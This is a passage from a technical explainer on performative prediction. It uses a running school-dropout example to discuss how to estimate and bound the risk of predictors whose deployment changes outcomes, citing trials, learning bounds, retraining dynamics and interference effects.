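Their proof uses a population in which everyone has the same features and half have $Y = 1$. In the pupil example, we can set $a_1$ to either 0.4 or 0.8, with $a_2 = 0$, $a_3 = 0.6$ and $a_4 = 0.4$. Leaving these pupils unflagged is then wrong 70 percent of the time. Flagging them is wrong 80 percent of the time if $a_1 = 0.4$ and 60 percent of the time if $a_1 = 0.8$. The right decision therefore depends on $a_1$, and the wrong one raises the error rate by 0.1, which is $\epsilon/4$.

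More pre-deployment records can't help, because they follow the same distribution whether $a_1$ is 0.4 or 0.8. Any method will flag these pupils equally often in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

One response is to choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. In a version described by Kehrenberg and colleagues, Xue and Sun take the worst case over a set of shift models around a best guess, and they found that this can keep the true performative risk low even when the best guess is far off. In the pupil example, this method would select the cautious candidate, whose worst-case error rate is 0.414, compared with 0.430 for the original. But the error rate is highest when help works best. At $a_1 = 0.4$, the cautious candidate leads to 306 dropouts per 1,000 pupils and the original to 270. A school that wants to prevent dropouts should apply the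 worst-case rule to the number of dropouts instead of the error rate.

### When the shift model itself is wrong

A range of constants contains the truth only if the shift has the assumed form. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, studied what happens when it doesn't. In their method, the analyst picks a family of shift models, fits its parameters using exploratory deployments, and chooses the predictor with the lowest estimated performative risk. They prove that the risk of this predictor exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most

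$$2\,(\text{misspecification error} + \text{statistical error}).$$

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all predictors, between the true performative risk and the risk under the shift model that the analyst would fit with unlimited data. The statistical error comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. For many common families, the statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while the misspecification error stays the same.

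They illustrate this with a coin whose chance of heads depends on a published forecast $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The true chance is $0.5 + \mu\theta + \eta\theta^2$, but the analyst leaves out the squared term and fits $0.5 + \beta\theta$. If the exploratory forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted slope approaches $\mu + 0.75\,\eta$. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the slope is 0.275, and the analyst publishes a forecast of 0.81, which has an expected squared loss of 0.205. The best possible forecast, 1, has a loss of 0.200, and an analyst who ignored the coin's response and published 0.5 would have a loss of 0.250. The wrong model therefore captures most of the benefit of accounting for the response, and its excess loss of 0.005 is well below the 0.05 that the theorem allows.

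In simulations, Lin and Zrnic also considered people who change their features to get a better prediction. When they assumed the wrong cost for these changes, their method quickly settled on a predictor slightly worse than the best one, while a method without a shift model improved only slowly. They warn that a shift model is of limited use to someone who knows very little about how people respond.

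Before any deployment, an analyst has to assume the parameters instead of fitting them, and the range can be badly misleading if the family is poorly chosen. In one family from the paper, which describes self-fulfilling predictions, a person's outcome matches the prediction with probability $\beta$ and otherwise follows the old distribution. The PER under this shift is $(1-\beta)$ times the ordinary test error. In the pupil example, trying every possible $\beta$ gives a range from 0 to 0.25. If help halves dropout, the performative risk is about 0.40, which is outside that range.

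A shift model may also be right for most people but not everyone. Suppose up to 5 percent of pupils respond in a way the school hasn't thought of. They can change the error rate by at most 5 percentage points, so the school should widen its range from 0.31–0.43 to 0.26–0.48. The corresponding guarantee for choosing a predictor is looser. Lin and Zrnic's original theorem allows an excess risk of up to 0.10 for zero-one loss, while the restatement in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) would allow 0.20 in this case.

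### Limiting how many people respond

A school that can't defend any shift model may still know how many outcomes could change. Under zero-one loss, a label shift changes the risk by at most the share of people whose outcomes change, so the performative risk must lie within that distance of the test error. Suppose counsellors have time for only 200 of the 1,000 pupils, and only their help can change an outcome. With a test error of 0.25, the performative risk is then between 0.05 and 0.45. If help also never causes a dropout, the only possible change is that correct flags become wrong, so the range narrows to 0.25–0.45.

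*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives much more general bounds from the share of people whose data change. The bounds require that small changes in the model or the earlier data cause only limited changes in the later data, but they don't require the shift to take a particular form. The paper mainly considers an organisation that retrains a model on a sample of people who have already reacted to predictions, then deploys it to everyone.

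In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while everyone else defeats them. Suppose a navigation company tests its app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. If the test drivers behave as predicted and the others do the opposite, the app will look highly accurate in the test but predict poorly after the wider release.

To see how large the bounds are in practice, Rodemann and colleagues used German records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres in Germany can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 people, or about 3 percent. With 95 percent confidence, a model refitted to the records after these changes has an expected loss in the original population at most 0.3 above its loss on those records. Of this margin, 0.29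 comes from the 3 percent who changed and 0.01 from sampling.

A margin of 0.3 is wide, because the loss here is logistic loss, and a model that predicts 50 percent for everyone has a logistic loss of 0.69. The margin would also grow quickly if more people changed, because in this calculation the second part is proportional to the square root of the share who changed. If 12 percent had changed instead of 3, the second part would double to 0.58.

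The 0.3 figure applies to a population that has not yet reacted to the model. Rodemann and colleagues had to simulate the effect for a population that has. They took another 41,585 job seekers, gave training to the 1 to 50 percent with the highest predicted risk, and assumed that training always leads to a job. The bound became wider as more people received training. They call the simulation an illustration because a real application would need a record of past predictions. It would also need a sample that has already responded to a model, so a school can't compute these bounds before its first deployment.

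### Using a trial of other models

An organisation that has already run a trial may be able to narrow the range considerably, even if the trial didn't include the new candidate model. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) consider a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to one of several alerting models or to no model. They aim to bound the average patient outcome, such as survival, under an untested model.

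The difficulty is that hospitals randomise models, not individual alerts. If every model in the trial alerted only above a certain risk score, the data say nothing about alerts for patients below it. Chen and Oberst therefore make three assumptions:

- **Better performance does no harm.** If two models give a patient the same output, the outcome under the more accurate model is at least as good. They allow other measures of performance, such as the false alarm rate.
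- **One output is neutral.** When a model doesn't raise an alert, clinicians act as they would without a model, however accurate it is.
- **Outcomes have known limits.** Survival, for instance, is either 0 or 1.

The first assumption reflects the effect of trust on how clinicians respond to alerts. If trust had no effect, a hospital could learn the effect of every possible alerting model from a trial with two arms, one that always alerts and one that never does, because each patient would have had some chance of each output. But clinicians would soon ignore a system that alerted for everyone, so the hospital would learn little about how they respond to a system they trust.

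Trust also affects the constants in the PER. If counsellors act on fewer flags from a model they distrust, a less accurate candidate will have a multiplier closer to 1. The school could then no longer compare two candidates at the same $a_1$, as the table above does.

To compute the lower bound, the analyst looks for trial arms that gave a patient the output the new model would give. If that output is neutral, any such arm will do. If it is an alert, the analyst uses arms whose models were equally accurate or, failing that, less accurate. Let $S(x)$ be the set of usable arms for a patient with features $x$, and let $D$ be the arm to which the trial assigned the patient. By inverse propensity weighting, the estimate is the average over patients of

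$$\frac{\mathbf{1}\{D\in S(X)\}}{\mathbb{P}[D\in S(X)]}\;Y$$

when $S(X)$ contains at least one arm, and of the worst possible outcome when it is empty. The upper bound uses more accurate models instead of less accurate ones, and the best possible outcome where there is no usable arm. Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can tighten the population bounds without further assumptions, as long as the analyst uses the arms closest in accuracy to the new model.

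In their simulation, patients fall into four equally large groups, numbered 0 to 3, whose chances of developing a disease are 90, 70, 60 and 50 percent. Clinicians already watch group 0 closely, so an alert there raises survival by only about 10 percentage points. In the other groups it raises survival by about 50. Working out the results from the paper's inputs gives the following figures:

| Model | Groups with alerts | Accuracy | Survival | Bounds from the trial |
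|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (in trial) | None | 0.325 | 0.300 | |
| Trial model 1 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.436 | |
| Trial model 2 | 2, 3 | 0.375 | 0.569 | |
| New model A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.475 | 0.711 | 0.704 to 0.825 |
| New model B | 0, 1 | 0.625 | 0.481 | 0.361 to 0.625 |

Model B predicts the disease better, but model A saves more patients because it alerts clinicians to the people they would otherwise have missed. The two models' bounds don't overlap, so a hospital could choose model A without another trial. The range for model B is wider mainly because no model in the trial alerted for group 0, so survival in that group could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

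These bounds are on the average outcome, not on prediction error. But in the dropout example, the outcome is also the label. A flag is wrong whenever the pupil stays, so bounds on how many flagged pupils stay are also bounds on the number of wrong flags.

Suppose an earlier trial tested a less accurate model that flagged 300 of the 400 pupils the candidate flags, and 60 percent of those 300 stayed. Under the candidate, between 180 and 300 of these flags will be wrong. The trial's model did not flag the other 100 pupils, so between 0 and 100 of their flags will be wrong. Adding the 150 dropouts among the pupils the candidate does not flag puts the performative risk between 0.33 and 0.55. The school might also assume that flags do no harm, as Chen and Oberst suggest for alerts. If 25 of the 100 pupils would have stayed without a flag, the lower end then rises to 0.355.

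The school can partly check the first two assumptions if the trial included at least two models. Among people who got the same output from both, worse outcomes under the more accurate model would contradict the first assumption. Among people for whom neither model raised an alert, any difference in outcomes would contradict the second. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models that alert for different people, partly to allow these checks and partly to leave fewer people for whom the new model's output is untested.

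### Using the correctness of each prediction

The assumption that better performance does no harm is doubtful when the prediction is wrong. A wrong diagnosis from an accurate model that a doctor trusts may do more damage than the same diagnosis from a model that nobody believes. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues, including Chen and Oberst, instead assumed that more trust helps when the prediction is correct and hurts when it is wrong. They also let trust vary between groups of patients, since doctors may learn which groups a model is reliable for.

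This, combined with their assumption that a correct prediction leads to an outcome no worse than a wrong one would, narrows the range for outputs that no trial has tested. Suppose a new model alerts for a patient who never received an alert in the trial. Chen and Oberst could only bound the outcome between the worst and the best possible. Zhang and colleagues can use the outcomes of similar patients without an alert as a lower bound if the alert is correct, and as an upper bound if it is wrong.

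They tested this with data from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. The defendants' characteristics were real, but the judges' reactions to alerts and the outcomes were simulated. Outcomes were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for appearing in court and a small penalty for requiring bail.

| Earlier data | New model alerts for | Width, Chen and Oberst | Width, Zhang and colleagues |
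|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with alerts for scores above 3 | Scores above 1 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Trial with alerts for scores above 3 | A retrained score above 3 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| No model in use | Scores above 3 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| No model in use | Scores above 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

All of the newer ranges contained the true value. The last two rows are especially relevant here because they use only pre-deployment data, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a single-arm trial. As expected, the range is much wider for the model that raises more alerts, because nobody in the data received an alert.

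The method assumes that a prediction can't change the true label. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, since a patient has pneumonia or doesn't, whatever the model predicts. The assumption is false for dropout if flagging a pupil leads to effective help. A school could instead define the true label as whether a pupil would drop out without a flag, but in a trial it would not know this label for any flagged pupil. When Zhang and colleagues hid some labels in the third experiment, the range widened from 0.14 to 0.20 but still contained the true value.

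The school knows this label in pre-deployment records only because it is identical to the recorded outcome. The correctness assumption therefore rules out nothing, since a flag can't make the outcome worse for a pupil who would have dropped out anyway or better for one who would have stayed. The 400 flags could all turn out right, all turn out wrong, or anything in between, so the performative risk in the pupil example could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.55.

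## Choosing a model by minimising the estimated risk

A school usually has more than one candidate to choose from. It may compare several models or cutoffs, or let a training algorithm search through every setting of a model's weights. It can then compute the PER for each candidate and deploy the one with the lowest. Kirev and colleagues prove that, under a known linear label shift and with enough records, the chosen model's performative risk will be close to the lowest among the candidates. However, the chosen model's PER will underestimate that risk on average. A school may also have good reasons not to want the lowest performative risk.

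### Why the winning estimate is too low

Let $\hat h$ be the candidate with the lowest PER and $h^*$ the one with the lowest true risk. The PER of $\hat h$ can't be higher than that of $h^*$. Since $h^*$ doesn't depend on the records, its PER is unbiased, so

$$\mathbb{E}[PR_n(\hat h)] \le PR(h^*) \le \mathbb{E}[PR(\hat h)].$$

When the estimates are unbiased, the lowest estimate is on average no higher than the best candidate's true risk, and the true risk of the model it selects is no lower than the best candidate's. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, likewise separates the error in the winner's estimate from the loss from picking the wrong winner.

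In the earlier example of ten equally good candidates, the lowest estimate was 2.3 points too low on average, assuming independent errors. Real candidates tend to flag many of the same pupils, so their errors are similar and the lowest estimate is too low by a smaller amount.

The simplest correction is to recompute the winner's PER on records that played no part in the choice. The school can look at their features beforehand, for example to check that counsellors could handle the number of flags. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lets its algorithm use the features of the test data, but not the outcomes.

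Fresh records don't correct errors in the constants. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied methods that use a model to estimate the outcomes of decisions nobody made. They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no method could beat random assignment, but the model-based estimates showed employment gains of about 60 percent. Splitting the sample does not reliably solve the problem, because the search tends to select decisions whose benefits the model overstates.

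The PER also fills in unobserved outcomes, using the four constants. Suppose every pupil has a baseline risk of 70 percent and help halves it, but a small trial gives estimated multipliers of 0.3 for boys and 0.7 for girls. The model that minimises the PER would then flag only the girls. With equal numbers of boys and girls, its estimated risk is 0.605 and its true risk is 0.675. Evaluating the model on fresh pre-deployment records with the same multipliers would still give about 0.605, however many records the school used. To remove this bias, the school would also need to estimate the multipliers for the final evaluation from different trial pupils.

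### A bound that holds for every candidate

If a bound covers all candidates at once, it also covers the winner. For a class $\mathcal H$ of predictors and a known linear label shift, Theorem 4.1 of Kirev and colleagues gives such a bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ satisfies

$$|PR_n(h)-PR(h)|\le m,\qquad m=2K\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)+2\big(|\alpha_2|+(1+\sqrt2)K\big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

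Here $K = |\alpha_1|+|\alpha_3|$, $n$ is the number of records and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The coefficients $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ multiply $h$, $Y$ and $Yh$ respectively in the four-coefficient form of the PER.

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$ measures how well the predictors in $\mathcal H$ can fit random labels. We label each record by a fair coin toss and find the predictor that agrees with the most labels. We then take the share of labels it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, and average this difference over many sets of tosses. The result is 0 for a single predictor and 1 for a class that can fit any labels.

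The factor $K$ is half the largest change in loss that can result from changing one person's prediction. If help halves dropout, removing a flag changes the loss from 0.5 to 1 for a pupil who dropped out and from 1 to 0 for one who stayed. The largest change is 1, so $K$ is 0.5, the same as when predictions have no effect. It can never exceed 0.5, because all losses are between 0 and 1. A known linear shift therefore never gives the class's complexity more weight than it has in ordinary learning.

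The last term covers sampling error that would remain even for a class with no capacity to fit noise. It includes $\alpha_2$, which multiplies the old label. This part of the PER doesn't depend on the prediction, so it is the same for every candidate and affects the individual estimates but not the comparison between them.

In the proof, one record can change the PER by at most $2(|\alpha_1|+|\alpha_2|+|\alpha_3|)/n$, so the largest gap between PER and performative risk in the class is usually close to its average. The proof then bounds that average using the complexity term, by comparing the records with a second, imaginary sample.

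Corollary 4.1 turns this into a guarantee for the winner. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$PR(\hat h)-PR(h^*)\le 2m,$$

where $h^*$ is again the predictor with the lowest true risk. The margin doubles because the winner's PER may be too low while the best candidate's is too high.

These margins are wide. With 1,000 records, 100 candidates and help that halves dropout, Theorem 4.1 and a standard bound on the complexity give a 95 percent margin of about 0.22. A separate theorem for finite classes gives 0.08, or 0.064 with the tighter range from the cost table. For linear models with 40 features, the margin from Theorem 4.1 is useless with 1,000 records and about 0.10 with 100,000. A fresh sample is much better for reporting the chosen model's risk, because the usual margin with 1,000 new records is about 0.025.

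The corollary is more useful for showing that learning is possible at all. A class is agnostically PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can get within any chosen tolerance of its best predictor, with any chosen probability below 1, given enough records, and the number needed does not depend on the data distribution. "Agnostic" means that even the best predictor may make errors. For yes-or-no classifiers, the complexity of every learnable class shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $1/\sqrt n$, so the margin $m$ goes to zero. Every such class that is learnable in the ordinary sense therefore stays learnable under a known linear label shift. This result concerns only the number of records, and finding the minimiser may still take too much computation.

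### Training with a smooth loss

The PER jumps whenever a prediction changes from −1 to 1, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. Ordinary training has the same problem and usually replaces the zero-one loss with a smooth one. If a model gives a score $f(x)$ and predicts 1 when the score is positive, the logistic loss is $\phi(yf(x))$, where

$$\phi(t)=\frac{\ln(1+e^{-t})}{\ln 2}.$$

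It is never below the zero-one loss, and it is convex in the score, meaning that it curves upwards and has no false minima. Kirev and colleagues replace the two terms of the PER that contain the prediction in the same way:

$$V(f(x),y)=\alpha_1\big(1-2\phi(f(x))\big)+\alpha_2y+\alpha_3\big(1-2\phi(yf(x))\big)+\alpha_4.$$

$V$ is a convex upper bound on the cost if $\alpha_1\le0$ and $\alpha_3\le0$. In terms of the constants, these conditions are $a_1+2a_2+a_3+2a_4\ge2$ and $a_1+a_3\ge0$.

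A dropout flag that leads to effective help fails the first condition. If help halves dropout, $\alpha_1$ is 0.125. The loss is still convex, because the logistic function's symmetry means convexity requires only $\alpha_1+\alpha_3\le0$. But the loss is no longer an upper bound. For a pupil who stayed in school, it falls without limit as the score goes to minus infinity. For pupils with a baseline risk below one third, the expected loss has no minimum, so training would keep pushing their scores down.

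There is a simpler loss that avoids this problem. For each record, only the difference between the costs of the two predictions matters. A wrong prediction costs more than a correct one by

$$w_{+}=a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4-1 \quad\text{or}\quad w_{-}=1-a_2-a_4,$$

depending on whether the old label was 1 or −1. Minimising the PER is therefore the same as minimising an ordinary error rate in which each record has one of these weights. If help halves dropout, old dropouts have a weight of 0.5 and everyone else has a weight of 1. Standard software can fit a weighted logistic loss, which is convex in the score and never negative. If a weight is negative, the analyst can reverse the label and make the weight positive.

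The weights also show what the best possible predictor looks like. If $a_1+a_3$ is positive, it predicts 1 whenever

$$p(x)>\frac{1-a_2-a_4}{a_1+a_3}.$$

If the flag has no effect, this cutoff is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if help halves dropout, and falls to 1/3 if the flag makes half of those who would otherwise have stayed drop out. An analyst with a good model of $p(x)$ can therefore account for the shift by moving the cutoff, without retraining. Minimising the PER directly is more useful when the model is too simple to fit $p(x)$ well everywhere.

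### Experiments with simulated shifts

Kirev and colleagues used three datasets to compare ordinary training with training on $V$. In each, they changed the labels by a linear shift whose strength depends on a number $a$ between 0 and 1.

| Data | Label 1 | Model | Constants $(a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 synthetic points with two features | Drawn with a known probability | Linear | $(1-a,\ a,\ 1,\ 0)$ |
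| Credit records with ten features | Loan default | Neural network, one hidden layer | $(a,\ 1-\sqrt a,\ a^3,\ 1-a^2)$ |
| Folktables, Census data for California in 2018 | Income above $50,000 | Neural network, two hidden layers | $(a,\ 1-a,\ a^2,\ 1-a^2)$ |

The synthetic shift is the placebo effect, which disappears at $a=0$, while the other two shifts disappear at $a=1$. The credit and Census experiments used equal numbers of people with each label. Each of their ten repeats used a new balanced subset and simulated the shift again. Accuracy was measured on test records with shifted labels.

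When the effect was weak, both methods were about equally accurate. As the effect grew stronger, training on $V$ did better. Its accuracy approached 100 percent under the strongest effects. The results were consistent across repeats, and five other families of shifts showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. But no real person responded to a prediction in these experiments, and the new method was given the exact constants while ordinary training was given no information about the shift. The ten repeats measure only variation from sampling and training, not whether real shifts are linear or whether anyone could know the constants.

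The high accuracies are also simple to explain, because at $a=0$ the credit and Census shifts give everyone the label 1, whatever the model predicts. The cutoff formula shows that predicting 1 for everyone is the best rule when $a$ is below about 0.52 in the credit data or 0.62 in the Census data. At $a=0.5$, this rule is right for 75 percent of people in the balanced Census data. A model that uses no features would therefore match the best result over much of the range. Ordinary training with an adjusted cutoff would have been a more demanding comparison.

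All eight families of shifts satisfy the conditions on $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_3$. None of them describes a flag that reduces dropout without affecting unflagged pupils, because any such flag has a positive $\alpha_1$.

### Retraining that settles and retraining that oscillates

Kirev and colleagues also tested whether repeated retraining could find the same model. They simulated each deployment by keeping the features of the credit records fixed and using the known constants to generate the labels that the current model would produce. They then trained the next model on those labels.

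With constants (0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.3), this process settled on the same classifier as minimising the PER. Under these constants, people predicted 1 have at least an 80 percent chance of label 1, and the others have at most a 50 percent chance. At any boundary between the two groups, the average chance is above 50 percent, so a smooth model will tend to predict 1 for more people each time until it predicts 1 for everyone. That rule also has the lowest performative risk.

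With constants (0.8, 0, 0.48, 0.52), retraining switched back and forth between two classifiers. For example, someone with a baseline probability of 50 percent has a 40 percent chance of label 1 after a prediction of 1, so the next model predicts −1. That prediction raises the chance to 76 percent, so the following model predicts 1 again. The same happens to everyone with a baseline probability below 62.5 percent. Minimising the PER avoids this cycle by choosing the prediction that is wrong less often. For this person, that is 1, which is wrong 60 percent of the time, while −1 is wrong 76 percent of the time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists such oscillation among the risks of retraining.

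Even if retraining settles on a model, it can be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with an example. The model is one number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, deployment produces the outcome $z=0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z+\theta^2/2$. For a fixed outcome, the best choice is $\theta=z$. Retraining from $\theta=1$ gives 0.75, then 0.56, and so on towards 0. But the performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at 0, so each round of retraining makes the model worse.

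This also limits what some learning guarantees show. Rodemann and colleagues bound an excess risk that compares a model with the best alternative on the data the model itself produces. By that measure, $\theta=0$ has zero excess risk. Corollary 4.1 uses a more demanding comparison, which evaluates each alternative on the data that alternative would produce.

### When low risk means a bad outcome

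The main objection to minimising performative risk is that it can lead a school to reject a model because the model helps people. Suppose help cuts a flagged pupil's dropout risk to 0.3 of its original value. The candidate in the pupil example then has a PER of $0.55-0.3\times0.3=0.46$. A model that never flags anyone is wrong only about the pupils who drop out, 450 in every 1,000, so its PER is 0.45. A school that minimises the PER would choose the model that never flags anyone, even though it could expect 450 dropouts per 1,000 pupils with that model and only 240 with the candidate.

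The problem gets worse as help improves. If unflagged pupils are unaffected and flags never cause dropouts, the rule with the lowest performative risk flags a pupil only if their baseline risk is above $1/(1+a_1)$. This cutoff is 56 percent if help prevents 20 percent of dropouts and 77 percent if it prevents 70 percent. If help prevented every dropout, the rule would flag nobody, because every flag would be a wrong prediction.

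Medical researchers have found the same conflict. van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse models that use one yes-or-no feature to decide which high-risk patients get a treatment that nobody received before. If deployment changes outcomes, the model has helped if it becomes worse at separating patients with and without the bad outcome, and has done harm if it becomes better. They also prove that a model whose predicted probabilities match actual frequencies both before and after deployment hasn't changed outcomes, so it was useless for deciding treatment. A hospital that withdraws models when their accuracy falls could therefore withdraw models that help patients.

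One possible defence is that some people just want accurate forecasts. Even then, minimising performative risk can distort the forecasts. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study forecasts of how often a yes-or-no outcome will occur in a whole population. If the forecast is $r$ and the actual rate is $q$, the expected squared loss is

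$$(r-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first part is the forecast's error, and the second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which is greatest when $q$ is 50 percent. In ordinary forecasting, the forecaster can't change the second part. But if people respond to the forecast, the forecaster can lower the total loss by accepting some error to push the rate towards 0 or 100 percent.

Suppose a drug would cure 60 percent of patients, but a placebo effect makes the actual cure rate $0.2\,r+0.8\times60$ percent when the announced rate is $r$ percent. Announcing 60 percent would be exactly right, but announcing 63.3 percent minimises the performative risk. It raises the cure rate to 60.7 percent and lowers the loss by less than 0.001. If the drug would cure only 40 percent, the best announcement is 36.7 percent, which reduces the cure rate to 39.3 percent. Minimising the risk helps patients in the first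 case and harms them in the second because the loss depends only on how predictable the outcomes are.

The distortion can grow over time. Suppose half of each period's deviation from the long-run cure rate carries over to the next, and the company gives each period's loss 90 percent of the weight of the previous period's. With the same placebo effect, the announcements for the 60 percent drug approach 68.8 percent, while the cure rate approaches 62.9 percent. If the company instead announced the last observed rate, both would stay at 60 percent.

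When people act against the forecast, minimising performative risk can be better than ignoring their response. Suppose that, without a forecast, road A would be the less busy of two roads 60 percent of the time, and that drivers avoid whichever road they expect to be busy. If their response is as strong as in the drug example, announcing 60 percent lowers the actual probability to 56 percent. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is 55.7 percent, which leads to an actual probability of 56.9 percent, so both the error and the change in traffic are smaller than when announcing 60 percent. But if the response is strong and the forecasts update faster than drivers can adapt, the risk-minimising forecasts can swing between extremes and send traffic back and forth between the roads.

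These results are for a single average and a linear response, with no features, so the exact figures don't apply to a dropout model. The incentive to make outcomes easier to predict still applies, because doing so also lowers an error rate.

### Estimating outcomes and costs instead

A school can answer the objection by choosing a loss for steering instead of forecasting, in Kim and Perdomo's terms. The old records and constants are enough to estimate this loss, because each record's expected loss still depends only on the prediction and the original label.

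If the loss counted only dropouts and help never did harm, a school would flag everyone, so the loss should also include the cost of help. In the table below, helping one pupil adds a fifth as much to the loss as one dropout and, as before, multiplies that pupil's risk of dropping out by 0.3.

| Model | PER | Expected dropouts per 1,000 pupils | Total cost, measured in dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
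| Flag nobody | 0.45 | 450 | 450 |
| Candidate | 0.46 | 240 | 320 |
| Flag everyone | 0.865 | 135 | 335 |

The candidate now has the lowest estimated risk. It is lower than the risk of flagging everyone by 15 dropouts per 1,000 pupils, with a standard error of about 7. The school should calculate this standard error from the spread of the differences in loss for each pupil, because both models are evaluated on the same records.

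The learning guarantees also still hold. Kirev and colleagues point out that their analysis works for any fixed coefficients $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$, and any loss that depends only on the prediction and the old label has this form. For the total cost in the table, $\alpha_1=-0.075$ and $\alpha_3=-0.175$. Both are negative, so the smooth loss $V$ is a convex upper bound for the total cost, although it wasn't for the error rate.

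This reply is mathematically convincing, but someone still has to decide how much a dropout matters compared with the cost of help. Staff must also be willing to act on the resulting flags. Under the costs above, the best cutoff is a baseline risk of 29 percent, so many flagged pupils would have stayed in school anyway. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building social preferences into predictions can backfire if decision-makers disagree with those preferences and ignore the predictions.

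A school with a fixed number of places for help can choose a model without setting a price. If help prevents the same share of dropouts in every group and doesn't affect unflagged pupils, the number of dropouts prevented is that share times the number of flagged pupils who would otherwise drop out. So among models that flag 400 pupils, the best is the one that flags the most pupils in the old records who later dropped out, however effective the help is. The school needs the constants only to predict how many dropouts the model will prevent.

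## Checking the assumptions before and after deployment

The estimates so far assume that a pupil's outcome depends only on that pupil's own flag. This is false if tutoring places are scarce. The school may also never learn some pupils' outcomes, staff may change how they work once a model is in use, and dropout may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to predictions.

### When one pupil's flag affects another

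Mendler-Dünner and colleagues express interference as an inequality. For a person $i$ with features $x$ and a new model $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_i\mid X_i=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{deploy } h)]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}[Y_i\mid X_i=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y_i=h(x))].$$

On the left, everyone gets the new model's predictions, while on the right, only person $i$ does. For example, if a navigation app shows one driver that a road is clear, the road stays clear, but if it shows this to every driver, the road fills up.

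Kirev and colleagues use traffic as an example of a linear label shift. A street predicted to be busy has its chance of heavy traffic multiplied by $a$, and a street predicted to be clear goes from clear to busy with probability $b$. This assumes that each street's traffic depends only on its own prediction, but drivers who avoid one street have to take another. If a model marks one street in ten as busy, the drivers who avoid it spread over the other nine, whereas if it marks nine as busy, the drivers who avoid them all move to the tenth. A value of $b$ measured under the first model is therefore too low for the second, and the PER will underestimate how often the second model's "clear" predictions are wrong.

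With limited tutoring, the error goes the other way. Suppose the school has 200 places and runs a trial among the 400 pupils whom the candidate would flag. A coin toss decides who is flagged, which gives about 200 flagged pupils. All of them get tutoring, and their dropout rate falls from 75 to 37.5 percent. The analyst concludes that $a_1=0.5$ and computes a PER of 0.40. After deployment, 400 flagged pupils compete for the same 200 places. If half of them get tutoring, the average multiplier is 0.75, the performative risk is 0.325, and the flags prevent 75 dropouts instead of 150. The trial would be even more misleading if those places went to struggling pupils before the model existed. Flags might then only move tutoring from one pupil to another, but the trial would still find a large effect.

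Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem as a queue in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*. Their main example is a Kenyan programme in which staff contact tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. With a fixed number of staff, the effect per patient starts to shrink once enrolment passes a threshold. Adding participants can therefore make a trial less likely to detect an effect. They recommend that every such trial report how quickly people got the service. For a school, this means recording how long flagged pupils wait for a tutor.

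Cases can also affect one another through the staff who decide them, which can bias a trial in a direction that is hard to guess in advance. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a Wisconsin trial in which a single judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases only. A judge who wants to treat cases consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time. In one of the paper's models, the judge follows the score only once the share of past cases with a score exceeds some threshold. If that threshold were 60 percent, this trial would show no effect, although the judge would follow every score after full deployment. In another model, the judge responds less as high-risk scores accumulate, so a half-scale trial would overestimate the effect.

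The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as schools. This works under partial interference, which *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) defines as outcomes that depend only on treatments within the same cluster. In the tutoring example, schools that flag every eligible pupil would show the multiplier of 0.75, provided the number of places per flag stays the same after launch. Raji and Liu also describe a two-level design that randomises the share of people treated in each group. For example, some schools could flag half of the eligible pupils and others all of them. An effect that shrinks as the share rises is a clear sign of interference, as is a change among unflagged pupils in schools that use flags.

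Group randomisation makes estimates less precise, because pupils in the same school tend to have similar outcomes. The choice of which group to randomise also matters. The child-protection experiment in *Better Together?* (2025) randomised each household once, so workers never saw a score for a control family during the trial. But workers knew that scores would be missing for some families at random, and what they learned from one family's score could still have affected how they judged the next family.

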